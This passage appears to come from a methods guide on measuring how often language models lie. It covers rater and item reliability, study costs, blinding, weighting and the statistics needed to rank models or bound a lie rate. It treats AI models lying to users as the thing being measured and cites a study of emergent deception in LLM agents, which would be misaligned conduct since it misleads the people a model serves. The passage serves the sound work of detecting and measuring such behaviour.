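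Doubling the samples barely helps because it leaves the model × wording error at 0.0300. With one wording, Eρ² cannot exceed 0.10/0.13 = 0.77, however many items, samples and raters the study uses.

Estimates from a small pilot are unstable, so researchers should repeat the calculation with other plausible values. If the model × wording variance were twice as large, Eρ² would be 0.56 for the first design and 0.77 for the second. If it were zero, the figures would be 0.84 and 0.87. The second design is better in either case, although its reliability is uncertain. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports a similar result from simulations, in which the pilot data identified the most useful design change every time under the standard assumptions.

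### Sharing the work between raters

In the second design, each of the four raters scores one wording of every item. The assignments rotate so that each rater scores every style six or seven times per model. The same rater should score a given prompt for all the models, so that if the rater is strict about one scenario, it affects every model equally.

This design saves ratings by having only one person score each response, so researchers cannot measure from its data alone how much raters disagree about the same response. If they assigned the responses randomly, they can still detect a large difference in severity by comparing the raters' averages. But the residual stays mixed with the sampling noise, so the predicted Eρ² of 0.82 depends on using the pilot to separate them.

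If the pilot used different people or an earlier version of the rubric, more than one rater needs to score some of the responses in the main study. With ten models there are 1,000 responses, each scored by one rater, so having all four raters score a random 50 adds 150 ratings, or 15%. These ratings also show whether the raters still apply the rubric as they did in the pilot.

### Ten tasks and one rater

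Brennan's 2000 article shows how adding tasks can help more than adding raters, using data from the Californian science assessment (Shavelson, Baxter and Gao, 1993). The student × rater variance was zero, so relative error comes only from the student × task variance (0.493) and the residual (0.148). The variance between students was 0.298.

- With five tasks and three raters, the relative error is 0.493/5 + 0.148/15 = 0.108, so Eρ² = 0.298/(0.298 + 0.108) = 0.73.
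- With ten tasks and one rater, it is 0.493/10 + 0.148/10 = 0.064, so Eρ² = 0.298/(0.298 + 0.064) = 0.82.

The second design is more reliable, although it uses 10 ratings per student instead of 15. Φ also rises, from 0.70 to 0.80. Brennan suggests one rater might be enough here because the scoring rules were well defined and the raters were well trained.

Using one rater is riskier if raters differ in which students, or which AI systems, they favour. Brennan's invented writing test has a student × rater variance of 0.04. With six ratings per student, Eρ² is 0.74 if two raters both mark the same three questions and 0.75 if one rater marks six questions. With the same number of ratings, it rises to 0.79 if two raters split the six questions, marking three each.

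### How many people should rate each response?

The number of raters and the number of ratings per response are separate choices. If the number of raters and the total number of ratings are fixed, one rating per response is at least as good as two for estimating an average score. Using one rating instead of two doubles the number of responses, which reduces sampling noise, and also reduces the model × item error if the extra responses come from new items. The residual error depends on the total number of ratings, and the model × rater error depends on the number of raters, so neither changes.

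Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied how to choose the better of two classifiers, such as two lie detectors tested on the same labelled responses. They proved that, with a large enough labelling budget, labelling each response once is better than labelling fewer responses several times and taking the majority vote. Suppose each label is right 80% of the time. A majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, which makes the expected gap between the two detectors' scores 1.32 times as large. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many responses reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which helps more.

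The theorem assumes that every label comes from a randomly drawn person, and it can fail if labelling errors systematically favour the worse classifier. Similarly, a small team of raters in an honesty study might be lenient towards one system. Collecting more responses would not correct this, so the study would need more raters. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for cases where unlabelled data are expensive.

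Other researchers recommend many ratings per item, but for a different purpose. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated two systems, one that matched human ratings perfectly and one that was slightly worse. They calculated how many ratings a significance test needed to tell the systems apart, using data such as DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. The test needed 1,000 ratings, one per conversation, when the measure was agreement with the majority label, but only 500, at 80 per conversation, when the measure compared the full spread of people's labels.

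Korn and Welty's (2026) summary of the work, *Building better AI benchmarks*, concludes that one to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. This advice suits a claim such as "half of readers would feel misled by this reply", but for estimating an average lie rate, more items are better than more raters. The 500 ratings covered only about six conversations, which would be far too few to represent the situations in which a model might lie.

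Pandita and colleagues treated the ratings of different items as independent, although the same people usually rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* corrects this by tracking who gave each rating. In DICES, 123 people rated all 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 if the analysis ignored the raters' identities and 0.045 if it included them.

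The correction was larger for a dataset of social media comments in which separate groups of raters had each rated a batch of 20 comments. Accounting for the batches increased the ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for the average error. An honesty study should therefore store an anonymous rater identifier with every rating and avoid giving each group its own set of items.

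Adding raters can also make results less accurate if the analysis has to estimate something about each one. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), spreading a small number of comparisons over more language-model judges made the ranking less accurate because there was too little data on each judge. Adding judges improved the ranking when there were plenty of comparisons. A human study could lose accuracy in the same way if it corrects for each rater's severity using only a few responses scored by more than one rater.

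### What the designs cost

The cheapest design depends on the price of items as well as ratings. Suppose that writing and checking a new scenario costs $40, a paraphrase $4, a rating $2 and training one rater $160. With the same variance components, a study of ten models would cost:

| Design | Ratings per model | Eρ² | Φ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items, 1 wording, 2 raters per response | 100 | 0.67 | 0.53 | $4,320 |
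| The same with 2 samples | 200 | 0.69 | 0.54 | $6,320 |
| 25 items, 4 wordings, 4 raters sharing | 100 | 0.82 | 0.69 | $3,940 |
| The same with 8 raters sharing | 100 | 0.83 | 0.73 | $4,580 |
| 100 items, each in one of 4 wordings, 4 raters sharing | 100 | 0.85 | 0.74 | $6,640 |

At these prices, 25 items in four wordings each cost less than 50 items in one wording and give a much more reliable ranking. Doubling the team to eight raters hardly improves the ranking, but it makes claims about the level of honesty more reliable because differences in rater severity average out over more people. A hundred different items would improve both the ranking and those claims further, if the study can afford to write them.

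Published studies have made similar trade-offs. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a competition for systems that answer questions with citations. The organisers could not afford to check up to 20 cited passages for every sentence, so they checked only the first, which let them cover more topics. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) paid crowd workers $0.004 per rating to test explanations of what single units in a neural network respond to. With about $0.70 to spend on each explanation, the researchers chose 90 inputs and two raters per input. One rater per input would have been about as good when they combined the ratings with predictions from an image-recognition model.

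Messing compared 360 possible designs for scoring the safety benchmark AILuminate with language-model judges. In the baseline design, one judge used one version of the instructions to score 141 responses once. Using three judges with three versions each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Using all five versions and making each judgment eight times would require 120 times as many judgments as the baseline and reduce the error by only another 5%.

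Nine times as many independent ratings of new items would cut the standard error by 67%. The projected cut is smaller because the extra judgments come from only three judges and concern the same 141 responses. A ninefold increase that is easy for language models can be impractical for people. At three minutes each, the 1,000 human ratings in the invented study take 50 hours, and 9,000 would take 450.

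A study can combine human and model ratings by having a language model score every response and people review a random sample to correct the model's average score. If the model's scores explain half of the variance in human scores, scoring 1,000 responses with the model and having people review 200 of them would estimate the average human score as precisely as about 333 human reviews alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides sample-size formulas for this design and notes that the model can reduce human work even if it agrees with people only moderately. Its framework does not cover inconsistent human raters, so an honesty study would have to account for rater error separately.

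### Blinding, drift and missing ratings

These calculations assume that raters treat all the models alike. Raters should therefore not know which model wrote a response, which result the researchers expect, or whether an automatic screen flagged it as suspicious. Removing names and standard formatting helps, but some models have a recognisable style. After the study, researchers can ask raters to guess which model wrote a few responses. If raters guess much better than chance, the blinding failed, and favouritism could explain a model's score.

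Random order protects the comparison from rater drift, a gradual change in strictness. If a rater steadily becomes 0.3 points stricter over the study and scores all of model A's replies before all of model B's, B will look 0.15 points less honest on average. Mixing the models in every session spreads the drift evenly over both.

Brennan treats the occasion of rating as a possible facet, but notes that its effect is hard to isolate because the raters or the details of their training may change at the same time. A team can check for drift by slipping 30 responses from the first session into the last. With the residual variance of 0.18, the average change in one rater's scores would have a standard error of at most √(2 × 0.18/30) = 0.11 points, so a drift of 0.3 points would usually be detectable. If the team clarifies the rubric partway through, it should rescore the earlier responses.

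Missing ratings can also favour one model. Suppose two raters are each meant to score 50 replies per model, and one scores 0.4 points lower than the other. If the stricter rater leaves after finishing model A and half of model B, model B's raw average is about 0.07 points too high. A mixed model with a term for each rater corrects this, provided the ratings are missing for reasons unrelated to the replies.

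The analysis cannot fully correct for raters who skip the replies they find hardest to judge, which are often the evasive ones. The study should count the missing ratings for each model and calculate the lie rate twice, first treating all the missing replies as lies and then treating none of them as lies. If five out of 100 replies are missing, the two rates will differ by five percentage points.

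Using a third rater to settle disagreements can also hide rater error. Brennan describes a common practice of adding a third rating when the first two differ by more than one point, so the final two ratings rarely differ by more than that. The standard error then looks small, even if the original raters often disagreed. Researchers should calculate the variance components from the original ratings.

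### Adding more suspected lies

If only 1% of replies are lies, a random sample of 200 contains about two, which is too few to test whether raters recognise them. Researchers can include more lies by using an automatic screen to select suspicious replies, as long as raters also see some replies the screen didn't flag.

Suppose a screen flags 100 of a model's 1,000 replies. Two raters score all 100 and a random 100 of the remaining 900, without knowing which are which. Each rater finds 40 lies among the flagged replies and two among the others. The raw lie rate is 42/200 = 21%, but each unflagged reply in the sample stands for nine. Weighting each reply by one divided by its chance of selection gives

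(40 × 1 + 2 × 9)/1,000 = 5.8%

The agreement figures need the same weights. Suppose the two raters disagree on eight flagged replies and two unflagged ones, which gives an unweighted κ of 0.85. Each unflagged reply stands for nine in the full set, so these disagreements represent 8 + 2 × 9 = 26 replies, and the weighted κ is 0.76. Enrichment also exaggerates the variance between replies, so the variance components need weights too.

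The enriched sample contains 42 lies by each rater's count, compared with about 12 in a random sample of 200. But ignoring rater error, the standard error of the overall lie rate falls only from about 1.5 to 1.2 percentage points, because the estimate depends heavily on the two lies that the screen missed. If the raters had scored only flagged replies, they would have found 40 lies but could not have estimated how many the screen missed.

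The chance of selecting a reply for human rating can also vary more gradually with how suspicious the reply looks. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) optimises the probability of requesting a human rating. Even when this probability is the same for every reply, its best value depends on the relative cost of human and automatic ratings and on how closely the two match. Researchers must record the probability for every reply, including those they did not select, because the weights depend on it. When they compare models, they must also weight each model's results separately, since a screen may flag one model's style more often than another's.

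## Which reliability levels support which claims?

In the invented study, using four wordings and four raters raised the predicted Eρ² from 0.67 to 0.82. Researchers usually judge such figures against a fixed cut-off, most often 0.7 or 0.8. Methodologists proposed these cut-offs for particular uses, few of which resemble comparing AI models.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

The best-known labels for κ come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). They called agreement slight if κ was no higher than 0.20, and named the four bands above that, each 0.20 wide, fair, moderate, substantial and almost perfect. They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them to help discuss one example.

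In that example, two neurologists read patients' records and classified how likely each patient was to have multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 64 of 149 patients from Winnipeg, and the published counts give a κ of 0.21, which is "fair". One more disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.20, which is "slight". The counts are more informative, since they show that the Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of the cases certain and the New Orleans neurologist only 44.

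James notes that language researchers usually apply this scale to κ and α, while medical and psychometric researchers often require an intraclass correlation of at least 0.75. Because κ is close to an intraclass correlation, a κ of 0.70 could count as substantial under the first convention but be too low under the second.

The 0.8 threshold has a narrow basis. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace it to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be significant when the coding's reliability was below 0.8. Researchers later came to treat values between 0.67 and 0.8 as tolerable, but many of them dropped Krippendorff's condition that the disagreements must be random.

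Reidsma and Carletta trained a neural network on labels with simulated coder errors, then tested it against both the flawed labels and the true ones. When the errors were random, the network did better on the true labels than on the flawed ones. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, which raised its score on the flawed test labels. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this could inflate the test score even at a κ above 0.8. A lie detector trained and tested on labels from raters who overuse "lie" would have the same problem.

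A study also needs enough data to show that its reliability meets a cut-off. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a help page for text-coding software, follows Krippendorff in basing the sample size on the lowest α a study will accept. For two coders and a label that makes up a quarter of the data, establishing an α of at least 0.667 at the 5% significance level requires 81 codings, and establishing at least 0.800 requires 139. If the label makes up only 5% of the data, the same formula gives about 560 codings for 0.800.

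Researchers often credit the 0.70 threshold to Nunnally's 1978 textbook on psychological measurement. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, went back to the text and found several standards for different uses:

- 0.70 is enough in the early stages of research, to save time and effort.
- 0.80 is adequate for basic research, which compares group averages and correlations.
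- 0.90 is the minimum for important decisions about individual scores, and 0.95 is desirable.

Lance and colleagues found 40 articles in 11 journals from 2000 to 2004 that cited Nunnally for the 0.70 threshold. Only four of those articles used it for scale development or early-stage research.

Nunnally set the higher standards because, even at a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of a score is almost a third of the standard deviation of the scores. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) goes further and calls it misguided to judge the precision of individual scores by a cut-off of 0.80 or 0.90, since the standard error measures that precision directly.

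Psychiatrists have accepted much lower values. The planners of the field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, called a κ of 0.4 to 0.6 realistic, 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable, and anything above 0.8 almost miraculous. Their main argument was that diagnoses elsewhere in medicine are no more reliable. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter in reply, objects that low values in other fields are not standards. One study the planners had cited, on skin infections in children, described its own κ of 0.39 to 0.43 as poor.

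The trials did set a harder test than most agreement studies, because two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart, so changes in what the patient said counted as error. The equivalent in an honesty study is to give the second rater a new reply to the same prompt. In the invented example with an inter-rater ICC of 0.69, this would lower the ICC to 0.49, because sampling noise would no longer count as agreement. A cut-off from one design therefore can't be applied to the other.

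The DSM-5 planners also calculated that if 5% of patients have a diagnosis and κ is as low as 0.2, a second clinician confirms 24% of the positive diagnoses and gives the diagnosis to 4% of the patients the first clinician did not diagnose. A label with reliability this low could help to choose which replies to examine more closely, but it would be a poor basis for calling any one of them a lie. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of statistics notes hosted by the University of York, states that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for.

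### Does a reliability below 0.7 disqualify a judge?

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the 0.7 threshold to language-model judges. Seven language models scored texts and images using the original instructions and three trivial variants, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. An ordered-threshold statistical model then estimated the underlying quality of each response. Marginal reliability is the variance of these estimates divided by that variance plus their average uncertainty. Choi and colleagues take a value below 0.7 as a sign that a language model lacks the basic capability to judge.

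By this standard, all seven models failed at judging whether replies in a set of conversations were understandable, with values from 0.34 to 0.53. But Qwen3-235B, the lowest, reached 0.87 when it judged how natural the same kind of reply sounded. Zhu objects that marginal reliability depends on how much the scored responses differ, so it isn't a property of the judge alone. Choi and colleagues varied the instructions, which shows how instructions affect the judge but doesn't remove the influence of the responses.

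The rating scale also matters. In Choi and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's marginal reliability for naturalness was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale, so the same model would seem unfit to judge on one scale and excellent on the other. Understandability was a yes-or-no question, which leaves even less room to distinguish replies. If almost all the replies were understandable, even a perfect judge would give nearly all of them the same label.

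High marginal reliability does not show that a judge is fit for use. For the image tasks, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, but the judges' scores had almost no correlation with human scores. The coefficient is more useful for comparing judges that score the same responses on the same scale.

### How often is a ranking right?

For a ranking, the consequence of unreliability is that some models end up in the wrong order. Suppose the models' universe scores and the errors are both normally distributed. The observed gap between two randomly chosen models then correlates with the true gap at √Eρ², because Eρ² is the share of the observed variance that is real. Two normal variables with an average of zero and a correlation of r have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so

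P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(√Eρ²)/π

with the arcsine in radians.

| Eρ² | Standard error / standard deviation of scores | Pairs in the right order | Wrong pairs among ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 75% | 11 of 45 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 82% | 8 of 45 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 85% | 7 of 45 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 90% | 5 of 45 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 93% | 3 of 45 |

Ranking accuracy doesn't change sharply at an Eρ² of 0.7 or 0.8. Raising Eρ² from 0.7 to 0.8 puts about two more of the 45 pairs of systems in the right order. To get 95% of the pairs right, a study would need an Eρ² of 0.976.

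These figures are averages over close and distant pairs, and leaderboard readers often care most about the close ones. In the baseline example, where Eρ² is 0.67, the study orders 81% of random pairs correctly. But if two models' scores are 0.2 points apart, the higher-scoring one has only a 70% chance of really being more honest, and at 0.1 points the chance is 60%.

For a claim about a particular pair of models, the minimum detectable difference is more useful than Eρ². In the baseline example it is 0.61 rubric points, about twice the standard deviation among the models (0.32), and only about one random pair in six truly differs by at least that much. A true difference of 0.61 would reach the threshold in only half of studies. The true difference has to be about 0.88 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

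Fixing facets narrows the claim and lowers the threshold:

| The claim covers | Relative error variance | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Other items, wordings and raters | 0.0488 | 0.61 |
| These items, in other wordings and with other raters | 0.0458 | 0.59 |
| These items in this wording, with other raters | 0.0158 | 0.35 |
| These items, this wording and these raters | 0.0058 | 0.21 |

An observed gap of 0.40 points would show that one model is more honest on these items as worded, even with different raters, but not that it is more honest in general. Limiting the claim to these items, but in any wording, barely helps because most of the error comes from using a single wording.

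### Has a new version improved?

Developers often compare a new version's score with the score they published for the old one. If different people rated the two versions, differences in the raters' strictness do not cancel out. In the baseline example, with the same items and wording but a new pair of raters, the difference needed for a general claim rises from 0.61 to 0.76 points. The required difference comes back down if the same raters score both versions' replies, mixed together and without labels.

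The real threshold may be lower than 0.61, because two versions of one model probably respond similarly to scenarios and wordings. Researchers can estimate the error by subtracting the old version's score from the new one's on each item and measuring how much the differences vary. This estimate includes error from items and samples, but if the claim extends to other wordings or raters, the analysis must also account for the error they add.

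Choosing the best of several candidates can create an apparent improvement by chance. Suppose a developer tests five equally honest versions, and their errors are independent with the baseline variance of 0.0488. The highest score will be about 0.26 points above the average of the five. The winner therefore needs a second test on items that were not used to choose it. Similarly, if the developer trained the new version on the test's scenarios, it needs a second test on scenarios that were not used in training.

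### When most reported lies are false alarms

A claim about a single response needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are lies and a rater labels 95% of the lies and 95% of the honest answers correctly. For 10,000 answers, the expected counts are:

| | Rater says lie | Rater says honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
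| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The rater flags 5.9% of the answers, almost six times the true lie rate, and only 95 of the 590 flagged answers (16%) are real lies. Two such raters would have a κ of 0.14, but κ doesn't measure how many of the flags are wrong.

A second rater can check the flagged answers. If this rater is equally accurate and makes independent errors, both raters will flag about 90 lies and 25 honest answers, so 78% of the confirmed flags are right. A third independent check would raise this to 99%, but the three checks together would miss 14% of the lies. Extra checks would not remove errors that all the raters share.

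The accuracy a rater needs depends on how common lies are. When 1% of answers are lies, a single rater who catches 95% of them can wrongly flag only about 0.1% of honest answers if nine out of ten flags are to be right. When 20% of answers are lies, the rater can wrongly flag up to about 2.6% of honest answers.

### Showing that a lie rate is below a limit

Researchers don't need to know which flags are wrong to estimate the overall lie rate. They can take the earlier formula for the share of answers that a rater calls lies and solve it for the true lie rate, π. With Se for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate (1 − Sp), this gives

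π = (flag rate − f) / (Se − f)

In the example, (0.059 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the correct 1%.

The estimated lie rate is very sensitive to f when lies are rare. If the researchers assumed f was 4%, they would estimate a lie rate of 2.1%, and if they assumed it was 6%, the estimate would be slightly negative. An error in Se matters much less. Using 85% instead of 95% changes the estimate only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

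Estimating the false-alarm rate f precisely takes many answers known to be honest. With 200 of them, the uncertainty in f alone gives the corrected lie rate a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Reducing the resulting 95% margin of error to half a percentage point would take almost 9,000. Lowering f first is usually easier. If an answer counts as a lie only when two raters with independent errors both flag it, f falls to 0.25%, and fewer than 500 known honest answers are enough for that margin.

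Clustered errors make the estimate even less precise. Zhu's judge had a false-acceptance rate of 10.4%, but the 95% interval was wide, from 5.5% to 15.5%, because the errors clustered by question. An honesty study with a false-alarm rate this uncertain could not distinguish a lie rate of 1% from one of 5%.

The limit also has to allow for chance in the flag rate. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 answers from the model and 1,000 known honest answers, and raters flag 5.9% of the model's answers and 5% of the honest ones. If Se is known to be 95%, the corrected lie rate is 1% and its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 2.8%. The researchers could claim that the lie rate is below 3%, but not that it is below 2%.

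Even perfect labels leave some uncertainty about how often a model lies. If a model tells no lies in n independent answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on its lie rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 answers without a lie. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, each combination of instructions and customer trust has at most 64 cases in which the customer is owed something. A model that lied in none of them could still have a lie rate of up to 4.6%.

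The study also runs each model without an incentive to lie, which gives a baseline rate of false claims. This baseline is a practical check on f for each model, although it may include the agent's honest mistakes as well as the judge's false alarms. Each model needs its own estimate because raters may misread one model's style more often than another's.

Comparing two models is easier if raters have the same error rates for both. The 95%-accurate rater flags models that lie 1% and 5% of the time at rates of 5.9% and 9.5%. The false alarms cancel in the comparison, leaving a gap of 3.6 points, which is 0.9 times the true gap of 4 points. A study may therefore show which model lies more even if it can't show that either is below a limit.

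Limits on a graded score work the same way. If the absolute standard error is 0.30 points, as in the baseline example, a model would need to average about 3.5 out of 4 to support the claim, with one-sided 95% confidence, that its universe score is at least 3.

### Minimums for particular claims

A calibration claim needs a tolerance, since no model is perfectly calibrated. Confidence ratings with a reliability of λ create a false gap between confidence and accuracy, equal to (1 − λ) times an answer's distance from the average confidence rating. To keep this gap within five percentage points for answers rated 0.25 above the average, λ has to be at least 0.80. A two-point tolerance requires at least 0.92. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.60, it takes three raters per answer to reach 0.80 and eight to reach 0.92.

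In the table below, "derived" means that the minimum follows from the claim once researchers have chosen a confidence level or tolerance. 95% confidence is itself a convention.

| Claim | Figure to check | What must vary | Minimum | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters apply the rubric alike | α and each rater's lie rate | Raters, responses | Lower confidence limit for α of 0.80 | Convention |
| This response is a lie | Share of flags that are right | Raters | 90%, which allows 0.1% false alarms if 1% of answers are lies | 90% is a choice; the false-alarm rate is derived |
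| A is more honest than B on these items | Difference in average score | Samples, raters | 1.96 standard errors, with items and wording fixed (0.35 points in the example) | Derived |
| A is more honest than B in general | Difference in average score | Items, wordings, samples, raters | 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance) (0.61 points in the example) | Derived |
| Nine in ten pairs in a ranking are in the right order | Eρ² | Models, items, wordings, samples, raters | 0.90 | Derived |
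| A new version improved | Difference on the same new items | Items, wordings, samples, raters | 95% interval entirely above zero | Derived |
| The lie rate is below a limit | Corrected lie rate | Items, wordings, samples, raters | One-sided 95% upper limit below the stated limit | Derived |
| The model is calibrated | Gap between confidence and accuracy; λ | Items, samples, raters | Interval within the tolerance; λ of 0.80 for the five-point example | Derived |

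The minimum reliability for claiming that raters apply the rubric alike remains a convention because the claim does not specify how much disagreement would matter. This minimum is also hard to meet when lies are rare. If 5% of answers are lies, raters who catch 95% of the lies reach an α of 0.80 only if they wrongly flag fewer than about 0.9% of honest answers.
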